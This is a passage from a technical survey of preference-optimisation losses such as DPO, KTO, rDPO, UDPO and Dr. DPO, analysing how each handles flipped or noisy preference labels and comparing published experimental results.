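KTO's tolerance of random flips comes from a general property that pairwise losses can share. An outer loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is the same constant $K$ for every margin. With a flip rate of $e$, the average loss on a pair is then

$$(1-e)\,\ell(m)+e\,\ell(-m)=(1-2e)\,\ell(m)+eK,$$

which is again the loss without flips, rescaled and shifted. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply such losses to DPO's margin and call the method SymPO. Their main version uses the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-m)$. This is KTO's loss on a desirable response, with the implicit reward of the rejected response as the reference point. A second version uses the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere.

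Symmetric losses cannot recover how much better one response is than another, so Nishimori and colleagues prove only that the trained policy earns a higher average reward than the reference model.

1. At the optimum, the implicit reward puts the responses in the same order as the true reward, because the loss favours whichever response wins most of the comparisons.
2. The density ratio $\rho$ averages to one under the reference model, so the gain in average reward equals the covariance of $r$ and $\rho$ under that model. If better responses always have higher ratios, the covariance is positive.

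The guarantee assumes that the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward, that every possible pair of responses can appear in the data, and that the data are unlimited. It also assumes that label flips don't depend on the example, although Nishimori and colleagues note that real annotators confuse similar responses more often. The guarantee is weak even then, because it covers only beating the reference model on average, which DPO also does under the same conditions when the flips are random.

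Nishimori and colleagues also claim to cover one-sided flips. They argue that one-sided noise is equivalent to symmetric noise at the average flip rate, because swapping the two responses in a pair reverses the label. This works for a judge who favours whichever response appears first, if the order is random. It fails for one of their own motivating cases, an annotator who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3. Suppose people prefer GPT-4's answer to a prompt 30 percent of the time, and the annotator reverses 40 percent of the records in which it loses but none in which it wins. GPT-4's answer then wins in 58 percent of the records. Training with DPO or any symmetric loss therefore produces the wrong order, even though the average flip rate is only 28 percent. Shuffling the answers does not help, because the bias depends on which model wrote the answer, not on where it appears.

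In their first experiment, they trained a small image network to tell which of two handwritten digits is larger, using 10,000 pairs and 100 passes over the data. The labels followed the Bradley–Terry model before some were flipped. The table gives the percent accuracy on new pairs, averaged over five runs. The unhinged loss is the straight line $1-m$.

| Outer loss | Symmetric | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
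|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | No | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | No | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged | Yes | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | Yes | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The hinge loss did as badly as the logistic loss, even though flipped labels do not change its best margin on a unanimous pair. Over 100 passes, the network had enough time to fit individual flipped labels, which a bounded loss discourages. Symmetry isn't enough either, since the unhinged loss is symmetric but unbounded, and the network learned poorly with it even without added flips. The unhinged loss has the same shape as the linear value function that did badly in the KTO ablations.

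Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the preferred responses, then trained it for one pass on 20,000 pairs with beta set to 0.1. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference responses on 1,024 prompts. ROPO, an earlier loss, mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses.

| Win rate (%) | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
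|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

With 40 percent of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss is 2.5 points ahead of DPO on Anthropic HH and 5.2 points ahead on UltraFeedback. It was already ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips, so extra robustness accounts for less than half of each lead. The initial lead could come from errors already in the datasets, or the loss could suit this model and learning rate better. Two losses that correct for a known flip rate did no better than DPO here, even when given the true rate.

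The significance tests use ten rounds of sampling responses, so they don't account for variation between training runs. Nishimori and colleagues make a more restrained claim in the *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* version of the paper, where they describe SymPO as having "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high.

The differences are also much smaller than in the digit experiment, where the sigmoid loss beat the logistic loss by more than ten points with 40 percent of labels flipped. In a single pass, the model trains on each flipped label only once, and margins may stay in the range where the outer losses behave similarly. Symmetric losses should therefore help most in long runs on small, noisy datasets.

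## Pairwise losses designed for noisy preferences

A symmetric outer loss tolerates randomly flipped labels without an estimate of the flip rate. Other modifications of DPO for noisy labels use extra information, such as the flip rate, a confidence score for each comparison, or the policy's estimate of whether a label is plausible. Any claim that KTO or an f-divergence handles wrong labels well has to be tested against these modifications as well as plain DPO.

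The harm that noisy preferences do to DPO is easy to overstate. *ROPO* (2024) states that a 10 percent increase in noise can lower DPO's win rate by 30 percent, but Gao and colleagues measured a drop that steep only at flip rates above 40 percent.

### Corrections that use a flip rate

Let $e$ be the true flip rate, $\hat e$ the rate that a loss assumes, and $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ the DPO loss at margin $m$. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It treats each record as partly a vote for the other response:

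$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=(1-\hat e)\,\ell(m)+\hat e\,\ell(-m).$$

This loss is label smoothing. It is the same as softened DPO, except that it uses an estimated flip rate instead of a tiny constant. It therefore limits the policy's confidence without correcting the flipped labels, and when judges are unanimous, it leaves the policy further from the true preferences than plain DPO does.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it. They call the result robust DPO (rDPO):

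$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\hat e)\,\ell(m)-\hat e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\hat e}.$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, the two weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The 80 percent of records that are correct each contribute $1.33\,\ell(m)-0.33\,\ell(-m)$, and the 20 percent that are flipped each contribute $1.33\,\ell(-m)-0.33\,\ell(m)$. In the average over all records, the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, leaving exactly $\ell(m)$, the loss on clean data.

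A third loss predicts the record instead of the preference. If the policy's predicted preference is $\sigma(m)$ and a fraction $\hat e$ of labels are flipped, the recorded choice has probability $(1-\hat e)\sigma(m)+\hat e\,\sigma(-m)$. The negative logarithm of this is, up to a constant, the unbiased DPO loss (UDPO) of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*:

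$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{UDPO}}=-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\hat e}{1-\hat e}.$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same loss two years earlier but set it aside because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. Its minimum is still in the right place, because with the correct flip rate, the predicted share of records matches the real share exactly when $\sigma(m)$ equals the true preference.

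The table gives the gradient weight of one pair at $\hat e=0.2$, before multiplying by beta.

| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.2 | 0.985 | 0.785 | 1.319 | 0.042 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 | 0.300 |
| 4.2 | 0.015 | −0.185 | 0.348 | 0.011 |

rDPO pulls harder than DPO towards a label that the policy confidently rejects. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that correct labels are in the majority and get the same extra push. But the push never stops. Its weight stays above $\hat e/(1-2\hat e)$, here 0.33, however wide the margin. Only contrary records can offset it, and most datasets have one record per pair, so a large model can lower the loss indefinitely by widening every margin.

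The correction also makes the loss on individual records very noisy. At a margin of 4.2, the clean loss is 0.015, but rDPO's loss on one record has a standard deviation of 2.8 around that value. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for policies with a simple log-linear form and well-covered data, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. Im and Li's theorem has the same factor.

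In a test on film reviews, they flipped the preference labels on 40 percent of 10,000 training pairs and trained GPT-2-large for 1,000 steps. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. These conditions favoured rDPO, since the researchers had removed all pairs with similar rewards and flipped labels at random. In Nishimori and colleagues' experiments on dialogue, losses that correct for a known flip rate did no better than DPO.

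### When the flip rate is a guess

The flip rate of a real dataset is unknown, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune $\hat e$. On Anthropic HH they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best ranking accuracy on held-out pairs at 0.1, although published estimates of the share of inconsistent labels in this dataset exceed 25 percent. The tuned value is better understood as a training setting than as a measurement of the flip rate. Checking a sample of records against careful expert labels would give a real estimate, but it costs money and still counts reasonable disagreement as error.

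If the guessed noise rate is too low, the losses correct for only part of the noise. With unanimous judges, a true rate of 20 percent and a guess of 10 percent, rDPO and UDPO both end at a predicted preference of 87.5 percent. If the guess is too high, the best margin is infinite under both losses, and rDPO's average loss has no lower limit.

Wang, Liu and colleagues present UDPO's behaviour here as an advantage. They prove that overstating the flip rate doesn't change the best solution, as long as the estimate stays below 50 percent. However, the proof assumes that the true preference is certain, in which case the best margin is already infinite. If 80 percent of judges really prefer one response and no label is flipped, UDPO with $\hat e=0.2$ treats all of the disagreement as error and pushes the predicted preference toward certainty.

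UDPO's suggested default, $a=0.8$, corresponds to a flip rate of 44 percent, so the loss treats any majority above 56 percent as unanimous. This is close to what a symmetric loss does. As $a$ approaches 1, the UDPO loss divided by $1-a$ approaches $\sigma(-m)$, the sigmoid loss in SymPO. At $a=0.8$, the rescaled gradient weights of the two losses are already within 25 percent of each other. Increasing $a$ therefore moves the loss from DPO to the sigmoid loss.

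Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the following win rates against the starting model in tests on Llama-3.2-3B, using 1,000 test prompts and GPT-5 as judge. They tried three settings of each correction at every noise level.

| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, 40% flips | TL;DR, no added flips | TL;DR, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
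| rDPO | 88.0 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 77.2 |

cDPO brings almost nothing, as its formula suggests. rDPO and UDPO are far ahead of DPO with 40 percent flips and nearly level with each other. On TL;DR, though, UDPO's 21-point lead over DPO includes 14 points that were there before anyone flipped a label. The original labels contain errors, but these runs also made three passes over the data, and DPO's win rate on TL;DR is known to fall with repeated passes. Part of the gain is probably protection against over-optimization.

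Three human annotators also judged 100 responses from Qwen-3-1.7B trained on HH with 40 percent of the preference labels flipped. They preferred UDPO's responses to the starting model's 67.6 percent of the time, and preferred DPO's to the starting model's 62.6 percent of the time. GPT-5's win rates on the same test were 71 and 62 percent, a wider gap.

### Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model against the worst dataset within some distance of the real one. Wu, Xie and colleagues applied the idea to DPO in 2025, with KL divergence as the distance. Their loss, Dr. DPO, replaces the ordinary average over pairs:

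$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\ell(m)/\beta'}\big]=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell(m)]+\beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}.$$

Here $P$ is the dataset, $Q$ is a reweighted version of it, and $\beta'$ is a new setting unrelated to DPO's beta. The second form contains a minimum, although the method's name suggests a worst-case loss. Dr. DPO therefore picks the most favourable reweighting near the dataset, in which each pair's weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$. A worst-case loss would have a maximum instead and would give extra weight to pairs with high losses, which include the mislabelled ones.

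Dr. DPO therefore helps with flipped labels. In the earlier example, where the policy ranks every pair correctly but 20 percent of the labels are flipped, the flipped pairs supply 20 percent of Dr. DPO's gradient weight with $\beta'=1$, compared with 94 percent of DPO's. Minimising Dr. DPO over a whole dataset with $\beta'=1$ is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss, so this correction also reduces to a symmetric loss. When $\beta'$ is above 1, the best margin is finite but larger than DPO's by a factor of $\beta'/(\beta'-1)$. With $\beta'=2$ and 20 percent of records opposed, this margin implies a preference of 94 percent instead of DPO's 80 percent.

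Dr. DPO needs no flip rate and adds almost no computation, but it requires choosing $\beta'$. It compares the pairs in a batch, so with one pair per batch it is the same as DPO. Early in training, when all margins are near zero, it cannot distinguish good labels from bad ones. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' comparison, it had the best result of any loss on TL;DR with 40 percent flips, at 82.9 percent, but fell 4 points behind UDPO on HH. It helped little on ordinary UltraFeedback labels, winning 48.7 percent of comparisons with plain DPO when Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B.

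DPO-PRO does contain a real worst case. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, argue that guarding against changes in the whole dataset wastes effort on prompts and responses that are not in doubt. They let only the preference probability vary. If a judge gives the first response a probability $q$ of being better, the loss uses the least convenient value within a chi-squared distance $\rho$:

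$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The sign is the one that contradicts the policy. With $q=0.8$ and $\rho=0.1$, the probability becomes 0.67 when the policy agrees with the judge and 0.93 when it disagrees, and the best prediction is 67 percent. If $q$ is between 35 and 65 percent, the best margin is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the pair.

The formula needs a soft score, because if the data record only which response was preferred, $q$ is 0 or 1, the square root is zero and the loss reduces to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest getting soft scores by querying a language-model judge repeatedly or by converting a reward model's scores into probabilities. The formula adds negligible computation, but in their health application the judge had to assess each pair ten times.

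DPO-PRO's caution also makes its predictions less accurate than DPO's when labels are flipped at random. Suppose that 95 percent of judges prefer a response and 30 percent of labels are flipped, so that $q$ is 0.68. DPO predicts 68 percent, while DPO-PRO with $\rho=0.1$ predicts 53 percent, which is further from the true 95 percent.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and compared its responses with the dataset's preferred ones. With 30 percent of the preference labels flipped, DPO won 36.2 percent of comparisons, Dr. DPO won 38.8 percent and the best version of DPO-PRO won 35.2 percent. DPO-PRO led only when 60 percent of the labels were flipped, winning 29.0 percent to DPO's 27.0 percent. Most labels are wrong at that level, so a loss that learns less from them does less harm.

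DPO-PRO did better on the task it was designed for. An Indian maternal-health programme serves 2,100 mothers but can make only 210 service calls a week, and a language model writes the reward function that prioritises the calls. On a human-designed measure of success, the best DPO-PRO setting scored 5,797 and DPO scored 5,465. But DPO's score rose to 5,707 when 30 percent of the labels were flipped. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added noise prevents overfitting. Whatever the reason, a gap of about 330 points between methods is hard to interpret when noise alone moves the result by about 240.

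### Judging each pair separately

A single flip rate ignores that some comparisons are harder than others. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) gives each pair its own rate $\varepsilon_x$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{FA\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

With one constant flip rate, this is UDPO. A logistic regression estimates the flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. Training starts by warming up this flip model, then alternates between updating it and updating the policy. When a pair's estimated flip rate exceeds 50 percent, the gradient reverses and the policy learns the opposite of the label.

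The policy and the flip model are fitted to the same records, so the data can't distinguish the correct pair from its mirror image. The loss does not change if we replace $\sigma(m)$ with $\sigma(-m)$ and $\varepsilon_x$ with $1-\varepsilon_x$. A policy with every preference reversed therefore fits as well as the correct one when it is paired with a flip model that treats nearly every label as wrong. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorems by assuming that the flip model is correct in one case and that the policy is correct in the other. In practice, the starting point has to determine which solution training reaches, which may explain why the warm-up matters so much. On one dataset with 20 percent flips, removing the warm-up lowered ranking accuracy from 98.4 to 77.0 percent.

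The features also leave out direction. For instance, they include the absolute difference in length but not which response is longer. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer even when it is worse, records in which the longer answer won are more likely to be mislabeled, and this flip model cannot account for that.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback after flipping 40 percent of the labels, with flips that depended on each pair's content. FA-DPO won 68.5 percent of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO and cDPO each won 56.1 percent and rDPO won 55.9 percent. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, FA-DPO led cDPO by only 0.6 points. The noise favoured FA-DPO because it was generated by a logistic model using the same kind of features as FA-DPO. The flip probabilities that FA-DPO learned had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. In tests with the smaller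 Pythia-1B on the original labels, FA-DPO and DPO both reached about 67 percent.

PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, uses no features beyond DPO's own margin. After a warm-up with plain DPO, it handles each pair as follows:

1. Standardise the margin, by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. Turn the result into three weights. A high value favours "clean", a low value favours "flip", and a value near zero leaves some weight for "tie".
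3. Average three losses with these weights: $\ell(m)$ for clean, $\ell(-m)$ for flip, and $\log(1+e^{|m|})$ for tie, which shrinks the margin towards zero.
4. Mix the average with the DPO loss. The clearer the verdict, the more the average counts.

This method needs no flip rate or extra model, but it does need four new settings. At a standardised margin of zero, the three weights equal their initial values, so how readily the method treats a pair as a tie is largely a design choice. Standardisation can also make correct labels look flipped. For example, if all labels are correct and margins average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 1 is two standard deviations below average, even though its positive margin matches the label. The initial weights and the mixing step reduce this effect, but the method can still reverse correct labels on pairs that are merely difficult.

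Cho and colleagues' main comparison used UltraFeedback without added label flips. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rates against DPO were 61.4 percent for PLC-DPO, 58.9 percent for ROPO and 46.3 percent for cDPO. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO on that benchmark shrank to a quarter of a percentage point. Their table also lists an "rDPO", but they cite a different paper for it, so it may not be Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss.

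Weights can in principle repair any pattern of flips, as Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. If a share $q$ of records favours a response, and those records have weight $g^+$ and the others $g^-$, the best margin is

$$m^*=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

If the true preference is 90 percent and the flip rate is 20 percent, $q$ is 0.74, and giving the records that favor the better response 3.2 times the weight of the others restores the correct margin. This requires knowing which response is better. Qu and colleagues train a small network to set the weights, and prove that it can recover the clean solution when guided by a second dataset with clean labels. Since such data are scarce, their practical method instead requires the policy's preferences to stay the same when the prompt is translated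 into Chinese and back. The proof does not cover this substitute, and preferences that stay the same can still be wrong.

### Hölder-DPO and SquareχPO

DPO fits the predicted preferences to the records by minimising a KL divergence, which is highly sensitive to records to which the model assigns very low probability. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) replaces this divergence with the Hölder divergence, a family that statisticians developed for contaminated data. It keeps DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model, which f-DPO changes. In the resulting loss, Hölder-DPO, the influence of a flipped record is DPO's gradient multiplied by $\sigma(m)^\gamma$, where $\gamma>0$ is a hyperparameter.

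The aim is a property called redescending: as the policy becomes certain that a label is wrong, the influence of that label falls to zero. DPO, cDPO and rDPO lack it, since their weights on such a pair approach 1, $1-\hat e$ and $(1-\hat e)/(1-2\hat e)$. Fujisawa and colleagues say that no earlier method has it and list Dr. DPO among the failures. Their own formula for Dr. DPO contradicts this. Its gradient contains the factor $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, which vanishes in the same way as long as the data also contain pairs that the policy gets right. KTO's gradient vanishes too. (The same table prints cDPO with a minus sign, which would turn it into a rescaled rDPO.)

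Hölder-DPO's guarantee doesn't require knowing the flip rate, but it assumes that a correct model would assign flipped records very low probability. That holds for clear comparisons but not for close ones, where judges make most of their mistakes. When judges split 95 to 5 on a pair, a flipped record has a factor of 0.05 at $\gamma=1$. When they split 60 to 40, the factor is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for a correct record, so the loss barely distinguishes the two.

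The method can also detect wrong labels, which may turn out to be more valuable than the loss itself. After training, the probability that the model gives each record serves as the test, and computing it takes only a forward pass. The method also estimates the overall share of errors. Fujisawa and colleagues report substantial noise in Anthropic HH, and found that removing the suspected errors improved other alignment methods as well. The test will also flag some correct but unusual preferences.

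*SquareχPO* is a theoretical proposal that keeps χPO's link and clipping but replaces the outer loss with the Brier score, a squared error on the probability, $(1-\sigma(m))^2$. This loss never exceeds 1, and its gradient also vanishes on confidently misranked pairs. The bound limits the damage from any single wrong label, but it doesn't remove the bias that wrong labels cause together. If the judges are unanimous and 20 percent of the recorded labels are flipped, predicting 80 percent minimizes the expected loss, as in DPO.

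SquareχPO needs the flip rate to remove the bias, and it covers a case where that rate is known: a system can protect annotators' privacy by flipping each answer at random with a chosen probability before storing it. SquareχPO codes the two answers as 1 and −1 and multiplies them by $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20 percent they become 1.67 and −1.67, and the average for a unanimous pair is again 1. rDPO makes the same correction but has an unbounded loss, which SquareχPO avoids.

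The theorems show that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ under random flips, and the data need to cover only the comparison policy. They also apply to a harsher model in which a fraction $\alpha$ of labels comes from an arbitrary source, which includes one-sided flips. Some error then remains however large the dataset is, because one-sided flips can reverse a narrow majority. Corruption after the privacy step does more harm than corruption before it, because the multiplication also enlarges the false labels.

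### Carrying the corrections over to single labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues extend rDPO to IPO, SLiC, reward models and rankings, but not to unpaired feedback. None of the other papers presents an unpaired version of its loss either. Several of these losses would transfer easily to BCO, because its cross-entropy has the same shape as DPO's loss, with the score $u$ of a response relative to the reference point in place of the margin.

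One complication is that single labels need two flip rates. Swapping the responses in a pair turns one kind of error into the other, but calling a good response bad is a different event from calling a bad one good. Let $e_+$ be the share of good responses recorded as bad and $e_-$ the share of bad ones recorded as good. The unbiased loss on a response recorded as good is then

$$\frac{(1-e_-)\,\ell(u)-e_+\,\ell(-u)}{1-e_+-e_-},$$

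and the loss on a response recorded as bad follows by exchanging the two rates and the sign of $u$. With rates of 10 and 30 percent, the weights are 1.17 and −0.17 for a recorded good label, and 1.5 and −0.5 for a recorded bad one.

For KTO the same correction changes very little. If the rates are equal, it only rescales the loss. If they differ, it amounts to choosing the label weights so that

$$\frac{\lambda_D}{\lambda_U}=\frac{1+e_+-e_-}{1-e_++e_-},$$

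which is 2:3 in the example. When the dataset contains as many truly good responses as bad ones, these are exactly the weights that give the two recorded labels equal total influence. Ordinary balancing of KTO's labels therefore already makes the correction, without anyone knowing the rates.

UDPO, Dr. DPO and the Brier score could also replace BCO's cross-entropy directly, and DPO-PRO could use the share of judges who approve of a response as its soft score. Methods that check each example's label would be harder to transfer. In a pair, a strongly negative margin means the policy disagrees with the label, but a single score also depends on the prompt's offset, which a shared reference point does not remove. FA-DPO or PLC-DPO could therefore misclassify an example with a difficult prompt as mislabeled. PLC-DPO's tie state also has no direct counterpart for single labels.

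## How the objectives compare in experiments

The two best-known comparisons of KTO with DPO, both from 2024, have conflicting results. In the study that introduced KTO, it matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper, KTO scored lower than DPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models. Later comparisons have mostly found small differences, some favouring KTO and others DPO. Far fewer studies directly test the popular claim that KTO copes better with wrong labels.

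### KTO's own study

Ethayarajh and colleagues added KTO to their comparison of losses on seven Pythia and Llama models. The data combined Anthropic HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit. The KTO models were trained on the same pairs as the DPO models, split into single labelled responses. GPT-4 then compared every model's answers with the dataset responses used as targets in supervised fine-tuning, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

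KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every model size when they followed supervised fine-tuning. Without that stage, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the gap was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On Pythia, the two did not differ significantly.

Part of KTO's lead in the second comparison arises because DPO models trained without supervised fine-tuning first rambled and invented whole conversations, while KTO kept responses at roughly their original length. A judge told to value conciseness would penalise the rambling. On the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llamas, KTO was the only method in the study that, without fine-tuning, was competitive with its own fine-tuned version. On Llama-3-8B, KTO scored 11.3 percent on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 without fine-tuning and 10.6 percent with it. This advantage matters less to developers who start from a model that already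 follows instructions.

KTO's largest gain over DPO was in mathematics. In the KTO ablations, which trained Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback, the model solved 53.5 percent of GSM8K problems after KTO, 13.5 points more than after DPO. DPO barely improved on the starting model. On BBH, KTO led by 8.5 points, partly because DPO lowered the score. The two methods were within a point of each other on general knowledge and programming.

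If the GSM8K test had 200 questions, as the scores suggest, the 13.5-point gap is 2.7 standard errors. The gap is probably real, but the true difference could be from about 4 to 23 points.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether KTO was benefiting from paired data. They kept only one response from each UltraFeedback pair, which halved the data. KTO scored 50.0 on GSM8K and 49.9 on BBH, well above DPO trained on all the pairs. A similar test on OpenAssistant gave results in the same direction, but the differences were within the margin of error.

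The KTO experiments tested imbalance by discarding a growing share of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B. Even with 90 percent of them removed, KTO with rebalanced weights did better than DPO trained on the complete dataset. This is encouraging for anyone with few good examples, but DPO was a weak baseline at this size. In the same study's earlier comparison of four losses, preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The examples were also discarded at random, whereas in real feedback the rarer label may come mostly from particular topics or users.

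### The SimPO grid

Meng and colleagues tested many preference losses on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the two "base" settings, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the two "instruct" settings, they started from an existing chat model and trained it on a preference dataset built for it.

Han and colleagues reprinted the results beside those of f-PO, and their table is one of the few places where KTO, DPO and an f-divergence loss appear together. It gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, all in percent.

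| Starting model | AlpacaEval: start | AlpacaEval: KTO | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: f-PO | Arena-Hard: KTO | Arena-Hard: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 8.4 | 13.1 | 15.1 | 23.7 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 17.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.9 | 17.9 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 6.2 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 26.0 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 45.3 | 26.4 | 32.6 |

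f-PO uses SimPO's score, and SimPO already accounts for 72 to 88 percent of f-PO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval, so the grid provides little evidence about the choice of divergence. The gap between KTO and DPO is more informative. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the gaps of 2.0 and 2.3 points on the Mistral models are only a little over one standard error. The 4.0-point gap on the Llama base model is about two standard errors, and the 7.2-point gap on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is three. All four gaps have the same sign, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

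KTO beat DPO in some of the grid's comparisons. With Mistral instruct as the starting model, KTO scored higher on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, it scored higher than DPO with three of the four starting models when GPT-4 was the judge, but with only one when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The MT-Bench differences never exceeded half a point on a ten-point scale.

### Why the results disagree

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they emphasise different tasks. The grid's Mistral base setting nearly repeats the KTO experiment on Zephyr-β-SFT. Both start from Mistral-7B, fine-tune it on UltraChat and then train on UltraFeedback. KTO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was also similar, at 12.5 percent in the KTO ablations and 13.1 percent in the grid, so the two groups had probably trained similar models. But Ethayarajh and colleagues found their largest gains over DPO on questions with fixed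 answers, whereas Meng and colleagues' grid measures how much a judge likes open-ended responses. KTO could easily beat DPO on fixed-answer questions and still do worse on open-ended ones.

A low learning rate may also have lowered KTO's scores in the grid, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $5\times10^{-6}$ for KTO, ten times DPO's default for 8-billion-parameter models, so a comparison at rates that suit DPO could leave KTO undertrained. But they used DPO's default rate in their own experiments except where they state otherwise, and KTO did well in them.

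Noise in the data cannot explain the difference either. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's success on UltraFeedback partly to contradictions in the dataset's labels, but KTO trailed DPO in the grid's two base settings, which also use UltraFeedback.

The choice of training data has a large effect on the absolute scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with KTO, using their recommended settings, and reached 18.9 percent on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. In the grid, KTO reached 33.1 percent with the same starting model and data made for it. The evaluations may have differed in detail, but this 14-point difference is twice the gap between KTO and DPO. The first score is also below the model's 26.0 percent in the grid before any preference training.

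Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Ethayarajh and colleagues were testing their own method, KTO, while Meng and colleagues used both KTO and DPO as baselines. The grid from Meng and colleagues is therefore the more neutral comparison, at least for chat.

### Later comparisons on ordinary labels

Two other comparisons also favour DPO. In *RePO* (2025), which proposes another pairwise loss, KTO trailed DPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 in four settings, by 0.9 to 8.7 points, though KTO had the higher uncorrected win rate in the setting with the smallest gap. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports average MT-Bench scores of 9.05 for DPO and 8.78 for KTO over four instruction-tuned models. Nearly all of that gap comes from Mistral, where DPO scored 8.9 and KTO 7.9. The two tied on Llama-3 and Gemma 2, and DPO led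 by 0.1 on Qwen2.5. Both papers use many of the same baselines as Meng and colleagues, so they may also share some of that study's data and settings.

Cho and colleagues found a more even result when they used KTO as a baseline for PLC-DPO. They trained three models for one pass over UltraFeedback, without adding noise, and used a reward model to compare KTO's responses with DPO's on seven sets of prompts. KTO's average win rate against DPO was about 49 percent on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 51 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 57 percent on Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). On prompts from Anthropic HH, KTO lost to DPO with all three models, winning 44 to 46 percent of comparisons. These are single training runs, so the average results on the two Qwen models are effectively ties.

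DPO and KTO also performed similarly in a translation experiment. In *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts*, Vo, Nguyen and Ha (2026) trained a small T5 model of about 60 million parameters to translate historical manuscripts. DPO and KTO started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same data, with verified translations as good examples and deliberately weakened versions as bad ones. DPO scored higher on every measure of translation quality, but usually by very little. On BLEU-4, which counts matching four-word sequences, DPO scored 0.654 and KTO 0.646. Vo and colleagues describe such margins as trends rather than significant differences.

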